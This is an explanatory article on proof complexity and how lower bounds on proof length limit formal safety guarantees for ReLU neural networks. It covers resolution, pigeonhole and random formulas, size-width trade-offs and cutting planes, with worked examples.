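# How proof length lower bounds limit formal guarantees about AI behavior

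## What a formal guarantee is and what its length measures

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated property on every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For decades, engineers have relied on such proofs for computer chips and aircraft software, and researchers have been extending them to neural networks for roughly the last ten years.

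Proof complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how long proofs must be. Its central results are lower bounds, which show that certain true statements have no short proof under a given set of rules. These results matter for AI safety because a neural network can encode such statements, and a proof that is too long to write down or check is useless as a guarantee. How far this limits attempts to prove AI systems safe depends on what the guarantee claims and which rules the proof may use.

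Some things that people want from a network have no exact statement. Nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other properties can be stated exactly, such as robustness (a small change to an image should not change its classification), fairness (a loan decision should stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes), and the requirement that a small network give the same answers as the large one it replaces.

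### The claim and its two answers

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network takes a list of numbers and feeds it to several units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant to get a value z, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, which outputs max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive if it outputs 0. The final layer usually skips the ReLU and outputs the z values directly.

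A safety property is the claim that g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X. Here g(x) is the network's output on input x, τ is a threshold, and X is a set of inputs, typically a box that gives each input number a lower and an upper limit. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, states the problem in this form and requires every weight, limit and threshold to be rational. The whole claim can then be written as a finite string of symbols, and the length of a proof can be measured against the length of that string. Robustness also fits this form, with g as the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one and τ equal to 0.

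A single input x with g(x) > τ refutes the claim, and anybody can check it by running the network once. Proving the claim takes an argument that covers every point in X, because X is infinite and testing finitely many points leaves the rest unchecked. A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample or a proof. It is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer.

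### Two units, four cases

A network small enough to check by hand comes from Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, which compute ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Swisa and Katz ask whether the output can fall to −0.5 or lower. One line of arithmetic is enough to show that it can. At (0.3, 0.7), the first unit outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 0, so f = −0.6.

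For the same network, f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in the box, but bounding the two terms separately proves only that f ≤ 1, because the first term is at most 0 and the second at most 1. This bound ignores the fact that the units share the input x₁. Splitting into cases takes this into account, because once each unit's status is fixed, the network is a linear function and its maximum is easy to find.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that fall in the case | Output |
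|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
| inactive | active | none: x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ > x₂ would make x₂ negative | – |
| active | inactive | 0 < x₁ ≤ x₂ | −2x₁, below 0 |
| active | active | x₁ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ − x₂, below 0 |

The output never exceeds 0 in any of the four cases, and the cases cover the box, so the claim holds. But splitting on the second unit alone gives a complete proof in two cases. If the second unit is inactive, the output is −ReLU(2x₁), which cannot exceed 0 whether or not the first unit is active. If the second unit is active, then x₁ > x₂ ≥ 0, so the first unit is active too and the output is −x₁ − x₂. Splitting on the first unit instead leads to three cases. (For their own question about −0.5, Swisa and Katz prefer to start with the first unit, since its inactive case is settled immediately.) The same true statement thus has proofs of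 different lengths, and proof complexity measures the length of the shortest.

On a larger network, a verifier first bounds each unit's weighted sum over X. If the sum cannot change sign, the unit's status is known and the verifier doesn't need to split on it. Each split doubles the number of cases, so k undecided units give up to 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10^90 for three hundred.

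"Up to" is needed because many combinations may be impossible, as one was above. Soltanalian gives the example of a network with 32 units and only three inputs, which could in principle have over four billion combinations of active and inactive units. Each unit switches along a plane in three-dimensional space, and the maximum must lie at a point where three of these planes or faces of the box meet. There are 38 planes and faces, which form 8,436 triples, and Soltanalian's program checked every one. This method becomes impractical with many inputs, because the number of such meeting points can itself grow exponentially. To answer whether some cleverer argument could always avoid this growth, we need a precise definition of an argument.

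### From cases to formulas

Some verifiers, such as the one in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), use a true/false variable to represent whether each unit is active. In the small network, let a stand for "the first unit is active" and b for "the second unit is active". The condition "a or not b" then rules out the impossible case in the table.

A condition of this kind, an "or" of variables and negated variables, is called a clause. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a list of clauses that must all hold. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause hold, and a refutation is a proof that no assignment does. For example, the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" have no satisfying assignment, because each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one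 clause. A verifier has proved the safety property if it finds clauses that together exclude every combination of active and inactive units, leaving none in which a violation could occur.

Any true/false formula can be translated into a set of clauses that is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. Beame's *Proof Complexity and Its Applications* gives the standard translation, which introduces a new variable for every subformula and adds two or three clauses that tie it to its parts. The result is only modestly longer than the original. A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, so F is a tautology exactly when "not F" is unsatisfiable. Proving tautologies and refuting CNF formulas are therefore the same task.

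NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a program can check quickly. Beame's example is the question whether 1,906,001 is composite, for which "1009 × 1889" is a witness. "Short" and "quickly" mean bounded by a polynomial in the size n of the question, such as n² or n³, rather than by an exponential such as 2^n. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2^n. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is easy to check. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such witnesses. It includes the questions "Is this formula a tautology?" and "Does this safety property hold for every input?" For the safety question, the witness for "no" is an input that violates the property. Swisa and Katz note that searching for such an input is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP.

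### What counts as a proof

Membership in coNP promises short evidence against a false claim and is silent about evidence for a true one. To ask whether short evidence for true claims exists, one has to settle what may serve as evidence. The definition in use today comes from Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, and it is very liberal. A proof system for tautologies is a function f that

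- a program can compute in time polynomial in the length of its input,
- outputs only tautologies, and
- outputs every tautology for at least one input.

Any string w with f(w) = A is a proof of A. We can think of f as a procedure that reads the string, checks each step, and returns the formula on the last line, or a fixed tautology if the check fails. Beame prefers an equivalent version with a checking program V, where A is a tautology exactly when V accepts the pair (A, w) for some w.

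The time limit for checking a proof is measured against the proof's length, which the definition does not limit. A truth table therefore counts as a proof, even though a formula with n variables needs 2^n rows. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, considers it a great advantage that the definition also covers algebraic proofs. For example, the clause "p or not q or r" can be written as the equation (1 − p)·q·(1 − r) = 0, with further equations that force each variable to be 0 or 1, or as the inequality p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1. Deriving a contradiction from the equations or inequalities refutes the formula. The axioms of set theory also yield a proof system, in which a proof of A is a set-theoretic proof of the sentence "A is a tautology".

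Beame points out that any correct program that decides satisfiability gives a proof system, because another program can check, step by step, the full record of a run that ends in "unsatisfiable". The same is true for safety properties, since Cook and Reckhow defined proof systems for any set of true statements. When a complete verifier finishes on a safe network, the record of its run is a proof that the network is safe. If every proof of that kind is long, the verifier must be slow, because it has to produce one.

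### Short proofs for every tautology

A proof system is polynomially bounded if every tautology A has a proof no longer than some fixed polynomial in the length of A. Cook and Reckhow showed that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

If a polynomially bounded proof system exists, every tautology has a short proof that can be checked quickly, so the tautology problem is in NP. Every problem in coNP translates efficiently into a question about whether some formula is a tautology, so all of coNP lies in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers gives the reverse inclusion, so NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, the tautology problem is in NP because it is in coNP. Every tautology then has a short witness that some program can check quickly, and that program is a polynomially bounded proof system.

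Whether NP = coNP is unknown. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded, and most researchers expect NP and coNP to differ. A proof that they differ would also show that P, the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time, does not equal NP. Swapping a program's "yes" and "no" answers solves the opposite problem just as quickly, so P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

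P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. It may be settled soon. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes an OpenAI proof of a lower bound for matrix multiplication, a problem he had expected to be nearly as hard as P ≠ NP. But even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether NP equals coNP.

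*Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) describes researchers' plan to start with weak proof systems and prove lower bounds on proof length for stronger and stronger ones, in the hope of eventually covering all of them. They are still far from that goal. In January 2026, *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* noted that no known technique worked for the Frege system, the ordinary textbook calculus of axioms and inference rules.

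Results for particular proof systems are more secure than the broad conjectures because they are theorems. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson mentions in passing in *Podcast about the Topic*. Many researchers had relied on this conjecture, which held that deciding the satisfiability of CNF formulas with three literals per clause (a literal is a variable or its negation) takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Since the record of a solver's run is a proof, the result implies that for any δ > 0, some proof system refutes every unsatisfiable formula of this type in roughly 2^(δn) symbols. That may still be far more than polynomial, but truly exponential lower bounds for these formulas can now hold only for particular systems. The bounds already proved for such systems are unaffected.

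### Three ways to lack a proof

Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not rule out safety proofs for the feed-forward ReLU networks above, although people sometimes cite it as the reason nobody can prove an AI system safe. The theorem concerns true statements that have no proof in a given theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Bollig writes each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, "z ≤ 0 and the output is 0" or "z > 0 and the output is z", and chains the layers together. The result is a statement in linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums and inequalities for which an algorithm can decide every statement. Every true safety property of these networks therefore has a proof, at worst the list of all its cases. This decidability does not extend to every question about recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in and can run for any number of steps. Bollig's notes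 include the undecidable problem of whether such a network accepts any input sequence.

A different obstacle is that the statement has proofs, but all of them are enormous compared with the statement in the proof system being used. Neither human nor artificial ingenuity helps, because someone still has to write down and check the proof. The only remedies are to change the proof system or the statement. Proof length is the main subject from here on, and it is a separate subject from Gödel's incompleteness. Logicians had studied proof length before 1979, but Krajíček observes that their results rested on incompleteness and the halting problem and gave no insight into propositional formulas.

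Finally, a short proof may exist but be hard to find. Cook and Reckhow pointed out that if P = NP, a single program could decide, in a number of steps polynomial in n, whether a given statement of set theory has a proof of at most n symbols. Without P = NP, there is no such guarantee. Krajíček lists as an open possibility that every tautology has a short proof in one system but those proofs remain difficult to find. Better provers, including AI systems, can make the most difference when short proofs exist but are hard to find.

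A lower bound on proof length always concerns a named proof system and an infinite family of statements, one for each size n. It has the form "in system S, the shortest proof of the nth statement has at least f(n) symbols", where f(n) grows with n. It makes little sense to call a single formula hard in itself, because a new proof system could adopt that formula as an axiom and prove it in one line.

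A claim about proof length should name the proof system, as Cook and Reckhow's pigeonhole formulas show. The nth formula expresses that n pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n − 1 holes. Cook and Reckhow found polynomial-length proofs in a Frege system that also allows abbreviations for long formulas. In resolution, a much weaker system that underlies most practical satisfiability solvers, every proof of the same formulas is exponentially long.

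## Resolution and statements with only exponentially long proofs

Resolution has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B stand for any further literals. The rule is sound because, when both clauses hold, A must be true if x is false, and B must be true if x is true.

A resolution refutation starts from the clauses of a CNF formula, adds new clauses by this rule, and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and therefore cannot hold. The four clauses on a and b that no assignment satisfies have a refutation of seven lines:

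1. a or b (given)
2. a or not b (given)
3. not a or b (given)
4. not a or not b (given)
5. a (from lines 1 and 2, resolving on b)
6. not a (from lines 3 and 4, resolving on b)
7. the empty clause (from lines 5 and 6, resolving on a)

Anyone can check such a list by comparing each derived line with the two lines it came from, so resolution meets Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system. *Introduction to Proof Complexity* (Beyersdorff, 2026) explains that every unsatisfiable CNF formula has a resolution refutation, but this does not settle how long the shortest one is. Researchers usually measure length in clauses instead of symbols, which makes little difference here because a clause on n variables has at most n literals.

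### Search trees and learned clauses

The simplest way for a program to decide whether a formula is satisfiable is to branch. It picks a variable, tries it as false and then as true, and keeps picking variables in each case until its choices violate a clause. On the four clauses above, a program that branches on a and then b reaches four dead ends, one for each clause.

This search tree, turned upside down, is a resolution refutation. Beame, Karp and colleagues describe the conversion in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*. The conversion labels every dead end with the clause that the choices break there, then works back toward the starting point. Wherever the program branched on x, the conversion resolves the clauses from the two sides on x. If one of those clauses doesn't mention x, the earlier choices had already broken it, so it can label the branching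 point without a resolution step. The refutation is therefore never larger than the search tree. In the example, the dead ends are lines 1 to 4, the two branchings on b are lines 5 and 6, and the starting point is line 7.

Refutations of this kind are tree-like, meaning each derived clause serves as a premise only once, so a program that meets the same subproblem in two branches has to solve it twice. General resolution lets a proof derive a clause once and reuse it as often as needed.

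Modern satisfiability solvers learn clauses as they run. When a solver's choices violate a clause, it identifies which choices caused the conflict and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. It derives the new clause by resolution steps, so the log of a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a general resolution refutation. A lower bound on refutation length is therefore also a lower bound on the solver's running time, however well it chooses its variables. Conversely, with ideal choices and frequent restarts, a clause-learning solver can reproduce any resolution refutation with only polynomial overhead.

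In *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*, Raz describes a way of reading a refutation backwards that makes the difference easier to see. You start at the empty clause and ask for the value of the variable that the last step resolved on. You then move to whichever premise the answer makes false, ask for the next variable, and continue until you reach one of the given clauses. At each clause, you only have to remember the values that make it false. At "a or not c", for instance, these are a being false and c being true. Because you can forget everything else, paths with different histories can arrive at the same clause, which then appears in the proof once instead of many times.

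Beyersdorff uses pebbling formulas to show that the saving can be exponential. These formulas describe a network of nodes joined by arrows, where each node has either no predecessors or two. The clauses require a black or white pebble on every node without predecessors, and on every node whose two predecessors both have one. They also forbid any pebble on the final node. A general refutation can go through the nodes in order and derive "this node has a black or a white pebble" for each node in a fixed number of steps, so its length is proportional to the number of nodes n. For suitable networks, every tree-like refutation has length at least 2^Ω(n/log n), where Ω(f) means at least some positive constant times f once n is large enough.

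This distinction carries over to neural networks, because some verifiers only branch, while others also learn clauses.

### The pigeonhole formula

Some formulas have no short refutation even when clauses can be reused. The most famous example claims that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. For each pigeon i and hole j, let the variable x(i, j) stand for "pigeon i is in hole j". The formula has two kinds of clauses:

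- for each pigeon i, "x(i, 1) or x(i, 2) or … or x(i, n)", so that every pigeon has a hole
- for each hole j and each pair of different pigeons i and k, "not x(i, j) or not x(k, j)", so that no two pigeons share one

The formula has 6 variables and 9 clauses for three pigeons and two holes, and 110 variables and 561 clauses for eleven pigeons and ten holes.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution refutations of these formulas have length at least exp(Ω(n)), where n is the number of holes and exp(z) means e to the power z. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, restate this bound in terms of formula size. The formula has about n³/2 clauses, so its size N is proportional to n³ and the bound becomes exp(Ω(N^(1/3))). Doubling the exponent therefore takes a formula eight times as large. The bound still grows far faster than any polynomial,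 but it is below the worst case. Resolution never needs more than exp(O(N)) clauses for a formula of size N (O(N) means at most a constant times N), and Nordström and de Rezende point to other formulas that need exp(Ω(N)).

The upper and lower bounds for the pigeonhole formula are fairly close, since Raz mentions a straightforward refutation of length 2^n times a polynomial. Tree-like refutations are even longer and need length 2^Ω(n log n), according to Beyersdorff. A person can immediately see that the formula is false by counting pigeons and holes, and proof systems that can express counting have polynomial-length refutations. The lines of a resolution proof are clauses, which cannot compactly express a statement like "at most seven of these pigeons have holes".

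Nordström and de Rezende reason about all refutations at once by using a game, due to the logician Pavel Pudlák, between a questioner and a witness who claims that the pigeons fit. The questioner asks "is pigeon i in hole j?", writes down the answers, and may erase old ones. The questioner wins when the notes contain an explicit contradiction, either two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon excluded from every hole. Read backwards as described above, a refutation with L clauses gives the questioner a winning strategy that uses at most about 2L different sets of notes.

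Before the game, the witness assigns n/4 random pigeons to n/4 random holes and keeps this assignment throughout. The witness gives other pigeons holes only when the questions come close to determining them. Nordström and de Rezende show that to win, the questioner must at some point have a page that, for each of at least n/4 pigeons, either names the pigeon's hole or excludes at least half of the holes.

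On average, about n/16 of the pigeons on such a page belong to the witness's random assignment. Each of them has a probability below 2/3 of landing in a hole that the page allows, even given that the others do, so the probability that the whole page fits the assignment is exponentially small. The strategy has to work against every assignment the witness might choose, so the questioner needs exponentially many pages, and the refutation has exponentially many clauses.

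### Short proofs and narrow proofs

This argument depends on details of pigeons and holes. In 2001, Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson published a method that works for many formulas. The width of a clause is the number of literals in it, and the width of a refutation is that of its widest clause. Let w₀ be the width of the formula's widest clause, and w the smallest width of any refutation of the formula. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that a formula with a short refutation also has a narrow one. So if every refutation of a formula contains a wide clause, every refutation is long. This helps because showing that one wide clause must occur is much easier than counting exponentially many clauses.

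Their proof, which Beyersdorff sets out in full, works by fixing variables. Setting x to false in a formula F removes every clause that contains "not x", because such a clause now holds, and deletes x from the other clauses. The result is called F₀, and setting x to true instead gives F₁. Both have one fewer variable than F, and both are unsatisfiable if F is.

Suppose F₀ has a refutation of width k − 1 and F₁ has one of width k. They combine into a refutation of F as follows:

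1. Put x back into every clause of the refutation of F₀. Each clause gains at most one literal, and the empty clause at the end becomes "x". This derives "x" from F in width k.
2. Resolve "x" with every clause of F that contains "not x". This strips out "not x" and leaves the clauses of F₁.
3. Refute F₁ in width k.

The combined refutation has width k, or w₀ if that is larger. The same argument works with F₀ and F₁ exchanged, so it is enough for either one to have a refutation narrower by one literal.

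In a tree-like refutation, one of them always does. The last step resolves "x" with "not x", and separate subtrees derive these two clauses. If the whole refutation has at most 2^b clauses, one of the subtrees has at most half as many. Say it is the subtree that derives "x". Setting x to false throughout turns it into a refutation of F₀ with at most 2^(b−1) clauses. The other subtree becomes a refutation of F₁, which may still have nearly 2^b clauses but has one variable fewer. By induction on b and on the number of variables, F₀ has a refutation of width w₀ + b − 1 and F₁ has one of width w₀ + b. Combining them gives width w₀ + b for F. Every halving of the size thus accounts for one literal of width, and every tree-like refutation of F has

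size ≥ 2^(w − w₀).

In general resolution, the derivations of "x" and "not x" can share clauses, so neither has to be small. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson instead count the fat clauses, meaning those with more than d literals, for a threshold d that they choose at the end. There are only 2n different literals on n variables, so some literal must appear in at least a fraction d/2n of the fat clauses. Making this literal true removes all of those clauses. (Making it false leaves a formula with fewer variables, to which the same argument applies.) After d rounds, the number of fat clauses has shrunk by a factor of at least e^(d²/2n). For a refutation with S clauses, the choice d = √(2n ln S) makes this factor equal to S, so no fat clause is left. The width is now at most d, and undoing the d rounds with the three steps above adds at most one literal each. The total is w ≤ w₀ + 2√(2n ln S). Solving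 for S gives

S ≥ exp((w − w₀)²/8n),

which people usually write as exp(Ω((w − w₀)²/n)).

Dividing by n weakens the general bound considerably. If a family of formulas had w − w₀ equal to a tenth of the number of variables n, the tree-like bound would be 2^(n/10) and the general bound would be e^(n/800).

| Variables | Least number of clauses, tree-like | Least number of clauses, general |
|---|---|---|
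| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10^3010 | 1.9 × 10^54 |

At 1,000 variables, a solver that only branches cannot finish, but the bound for clause-learning solvers is too small to be useful. At 10,000 variables, that bound is 270,000 clauses, which a solver could still write down easily. At 100,000, no solver will ever finish. These figures are only lower bounds, so the true minimum may be much larger, but an engineer can't tell from the word "exponential" alone at what size proofs become too long to produce.

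The general form also gives no useful lower bound on length when w is below roughly the square root of n. Segerlind warns in a survey of the field that this can badly underestimate the length, because some formulas have refutations that narrow but still need a number of clauses exponential in a power of n. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a refutation that is both short and narrow. In *A trade-off between length and width in resolution*, Thapen (2014) constructed formulas with polynomial-length refutations for which all sufficiently narrow refutations are exponentially long. This is less surprising given the three-step combination, which builds one refutation out of two at every round and can double the length each time. Lower bounds are unaffected because they only need the narrow refutation to exist, but the length matters to anyone who hopes to find short proofs by searching for narrow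 ones.

### Random formulas

Random formulas can also be hard for resolution, so hardness is much more common than the pigeonhole formula alone would suggest. That formula encodes a puzzle chosen because it looked hard for resolution, and if only such constructions were hard, a verifier might never encounter a hard formula.

To draw a random 3-CNF formula, fix a density Δ and pick Δn clauses independently. Each clause contains three of the n variables, and a coin flip decides whether to negate each one. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^(Δn). Above a density of about 5.19 this number tends to zero, and almost every formula is unsatisfiable. (Unsatisfiability actually sets in at a somewhat lower density.)

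Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all of these unsatisfiable formulas are hard for resolution. In Beame and colleagues' version, for every fixed density above the threshold there is a constant κ > 0 such that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the shortest refutation of a random formula has at least 2^(κn) clauses. The formula's size is proportional to n, so this bound is truly exponential in the size, unlike the pigeonhole bound.

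The reason is a property called expansion. A variable is a boundary variable of a set of the formula's clauses if it appears in exactly one of them. A set that is small compared with n has many boundary variables, because there are enough variables that its clauses rarely share them. In a random formula of fixed density, this almost certainly holds for every set of clauses up to some constant fraction of n in size. Small sets of clauses are also satisfiable, so any contradiction must involve a number s of the given clauses that is at least a constant fraction of n.

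Segerlind's version of the argument turns this into a bound on width:

1. For each clause C in a refutation, let μ(C) be the smallest number of given clauses that together imply C. A given clause has μ = 1, and the empty clause has μ = s.
2. A resolution step derives C from two premises, and any given clauses that imply both premises also imply C. So μ(C) is at most the sum of the premises' values. As a result, μ cannot jump from below s/2 to s in one step, and some clause C has a value of at least s/2 but less than s.
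3. Let T be a smallest set of given clauses that implies C, and let x be a boundary variable of T. Only one clause D in T contains x. Because T is as small as possible, the other clauses of T do not imply C, so some assignment satisfies all of them and breaks C. It must break D as well, since T implies C.
4. Now flip the value of x in this assignment. D becomes true, and the rest of T is unaffected because x doesn't occur there. All of T now holds, so C holds too. Only x has changed, which means that x occurs in C.

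C therefore contains every boundary variable of T. T has at least s/2 clauses and many boundary variables, so the width of C is at least a constant times n. In the size-width relation, the exponent of the lower bound on proof size grows with the square of the width divided by n, so it is at least another constant times n.

Random formulas get easier to refute as the density Δ rises, but slowly. Beame and colleagues proved a lower bound of about 2^(n/Δ⁴) for 3-CNF formulas, ignoring constants and a small extra term in the power of Δ. They also gave an algorithm that finds refutations of length about 2^(n/Δ). It tries all values for the first 5n/Δ or so variables. In each case, so many of the remaining clauses have shrunk to two literals that these alone are contradictory, and such contradictions are easy to find. The algorithm's refutations become polynomial in length only when the density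 reaches about n/log n, or close to n² clauses. The two bounds show difficulty declining gradually, whereas earlier experiments had shown a sharp peak at the threshold, which some researchers had compared to a phase transition in physics.

"Typical" here means typical of formulas drawn in this way. Formulas that come from circuits or neural networks have structure, which can make them much easier, and Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem gives no estimate of how often they are hard. The theorem does show that a formula can be hard without clever design, because a lack of exploitable structure is enough.

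Some highly structured formulas are also hard for resolution, and Tseitin formulas are the standard example. Take a graph in which every node has three edges, and label each node 0 or 1 so that the labels have an odd sum. Each edge gets a variable with value 0 or 1, and the clauses require the sum of the three edges at each node to have the same parity as the node's label. This is impossible, because adding the sums at all the nodes counts every edge twice, so the total is even, but the labels have an odd sum. Adding equations in this way refutes the formula in a few lines, but if the graph is well connected, every resolution refutation has length exponential in the size of the formula. Beyersdorff derives this lower bound from the size-width relation with nearly the same argument as above.

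Random 3-CNF formulas have no such known shortcut, and they are also hard for somewhat stronger systems. *Random 3-CNF Formulas Are Hard for k-DNF Resolution* (Carenini, August 2026) studies a version of resolution in which each line may be an "or" of "and"s, with up to k literals in each "and". It proves that at every fixed density above 5.19, refutations need at least 2^(n^δ) lines for some constant δ > 0, as long as k is at most a small constant times √(log n).

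These theorems limit particular proof systems, not every possible algorithm. Any algorithm that refutes almost all of these formulas in fewer than 2^(κn) steps, where κ is Chvátal and Szemerédi's constant, must use reasoning that resolution cannot simulate efficiently. Clause-learning solvers cannot refute almost all of these formulas that quickly, however well they are tuned.

### More pigeons than holes can explain

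The size-width relation gives no useful bound for the pigeonhole formula as it stands. Each pigeon's clause has n literals, so w₀ = n, and Segerlind notes that refutations of width n exist, so w − w₀ is zero. Even if the difference were as large as n, squaring it and dividing by the number of variables, which is more than n², would leave only a constant in the exponent.

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson avoided this problem by allowing each pigeon only five of the holes. The resulting sparse formula has at most 5(n + 1) variables, and no clause has more than five literals. Setting x(i, j) to false for every forbidden pair turns any refutation of the full formula into a refutation of the sparse formula of at most the same length, so any lower bound on length for the sparse formula also applies to the full formula.

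They choose the permitted holes so that the formula expands. For every set of k ≤ n/c pigeons, where c is a constant, there must be at least k holes that exactly one pigeon in the set can use. A random choice of holes achieves this. Those holes replace the boundary variables, and a wide clause must mention each of them, so w ≥ n/(2c). The number of variables is now proportional to n instead of n², so the general form gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(n)), and Haken's theorem follows.

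The claim that m pigeons fit into n holes becomes more absurd as m grows, and to some extent shorter refutations do become possible. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (de Rezende, Nordström and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Samuel Buss and Toniann Pitassi found refutations of length about exp(√(n log n)), far below 2^n, when m is also about exp(√(n log n)). The known lower bounds had the form exp(n²/m), so they became trivial at n² pigeons, where both Haken's method and the size-width relation fail.

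Raz closed the gap by proving that for any number of pigeons, every resolution refutation has length at least 2^(n^ε), where ε is a constant of about 1/8. Alexander Razborov then simplified the proof and raised ε to 1/3. His bound for m pigeons is exp(Ω(n/log² m)), and de Rezende and colleagues explain why this covers every m. If m is at most about exp(n^(1/3)), then log² m is at most about n^(2/3), and the exponent is at least about n^(1/3). If there are more pigeons than that, a refutation either uses at least exp(n^(1/3)) of them and needs that many clauses to mention them, or uses fewer and is also a refutation for a smaller m, so the previous case applies.

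These bounds are stated in terms of the number of holes, n, because when m is exponential in n, the formula itself is exponentially long, and a refutation of length 2^n is no longer long by comparison. The bounds also grow slowly. If, for illustration, the constant in Razborov's exponent is 1 and the base is 2, the lower bound is 2^10 = 1,024 clauses for 1,000 holes and reaches 2^100 only at a million holes.

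Having many pigeons and having few permitted holes per pigeon make the formula easier to refute in different ways, and for a long time nobody had good lower bounds for both at once. De Rezende and colleagues proved such bounds. One of their results concerns a random formula with n^k pigeons, each assigned to exactly one of a constant number of permitted holes. For any chosen ε > 0, every refutation of this formula has length at least exp(Ω(n^(1−ε))).

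Raz's theorem has a consequence for the claim that no circuit of size t solves the satisfiability problem for inputs of length d, which is a version of P ≠ NP restricted to one input length. This claim can be written as a propositional formula whose variables describe the circuit. Raz reports that if t is a large enough polynomial in d, then for some ways of writing the formula, every resolution proof is longer than any polynomial in the formula's length. This is because a short proof would yield a short proof of the pigeonhole principle with very many pigeons. Raz remarks that this reveals little about whether P equals NP. If the claim is true, a proof will have to use methods that resolution cannot express briefly.

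## Stronger proof systems and the difficulty of finding proofs

Counting is one method that resolution cannot express briefly, and cutting planes is the best-known proof system that can. Each line is a linear inequality with integer coefficients, such as x + (1 − y) ≥ 1 for the clause "x or not y". The inequalities 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 are available for every variable. Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut*, state two rules for deriving new lines:

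- Linear combination: multiply two inequalities by non-negative integers and add them.
- Division: if a positive integer d divides every coefficient on the left of an inequality "… ≤ b", divide both sides by d and round the right side down.

Rounding is sound because the left side is a whole number whenever every variable is 0 or 1. A refutation ends with 1 ≤ 0.

### The pigeonhole formula in ten steps

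For three pigeons and two holes, the formula's nine clauses become nine inequalities. Three have the form x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) ≥ 1 and give each pigeon a hole. The other six have the form x(i, j) + x(k, j) ≤ 1 and keep pigeons i and k from sharing hole j. They lead to a contradiction as follows:

1. Add the three inequalities for hole 1. Each pigeon occurs in two of them, so the result is 2x(1, 1) + 2x(2, 1) + 2x(3, 1) ≤ 3.
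2. Divide by 2. The right side becomes 3/2 and rounds down to 1, so x(1, 1) + x(2, 1) + x(3, 1) ≤ 1. Hole 1 contains at most one pigeon.
3. Do the same for hole 2.
4. Add the results for the two holes. The sum of all six variables is at most 2.
5. Add the three pigeon inequalities. The same sum is at least 3, and together with step 4 this gives 1 ≤ 0.

This takes ten applications of the rules, because each application combines only two lines or divides one. The rounding in step 2 is essential. Setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies all nine inequalities, so addition alone cannot produce a contradiction.

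The method works for any number of pigeons. Suppose we know that at most one of the first k pigeons is in a certain hole, written s ≤ 1, and let y be the variable for the next pigeon in that hole. Adding the k inequalities that pair y with each earlier pigeon to k − 1 copies of s ≤ 1 gives k(s + y) ≤ 2k − 1. Dividing by k gives 2 − 1/k on the right, which rounds down to 1, so s + y ≤ 1. For eleven pigeons and ten holes, the refutation takes 650 steps, and the number of steps grows in proportion to n³, as does the size of the formula. Haken's exponential lower bound for the same formula therefore holds for resolution but not for this proof system.

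Pseudo-Boolean solvers search for refutations made of such inequalities. According to *Stabbing Planes* (Beame, Fleming and colleagues, 2017), these solvers handle the pigeonhole formula well but beat clause-learning solvers only in limited cases, because inequalities take much more work to process than clauses.

### Formulas that are hard for inequalities

Some formulas are hard for cutting planes too. *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (2026) studies formulas that encode the claim that a random graph contains a large clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. The graph has N nodes in √N equal blocks, and the clique must contain one node from each block. For a suitable density of edges, almost all of these formulas are false and need cutting planes refutations of length 2^Ω(N^(1/12)). This bound is exponential in a very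 small power of N, so if the constant in the exponent were 1, it would reach 2^100 only at 10^24 nodes.

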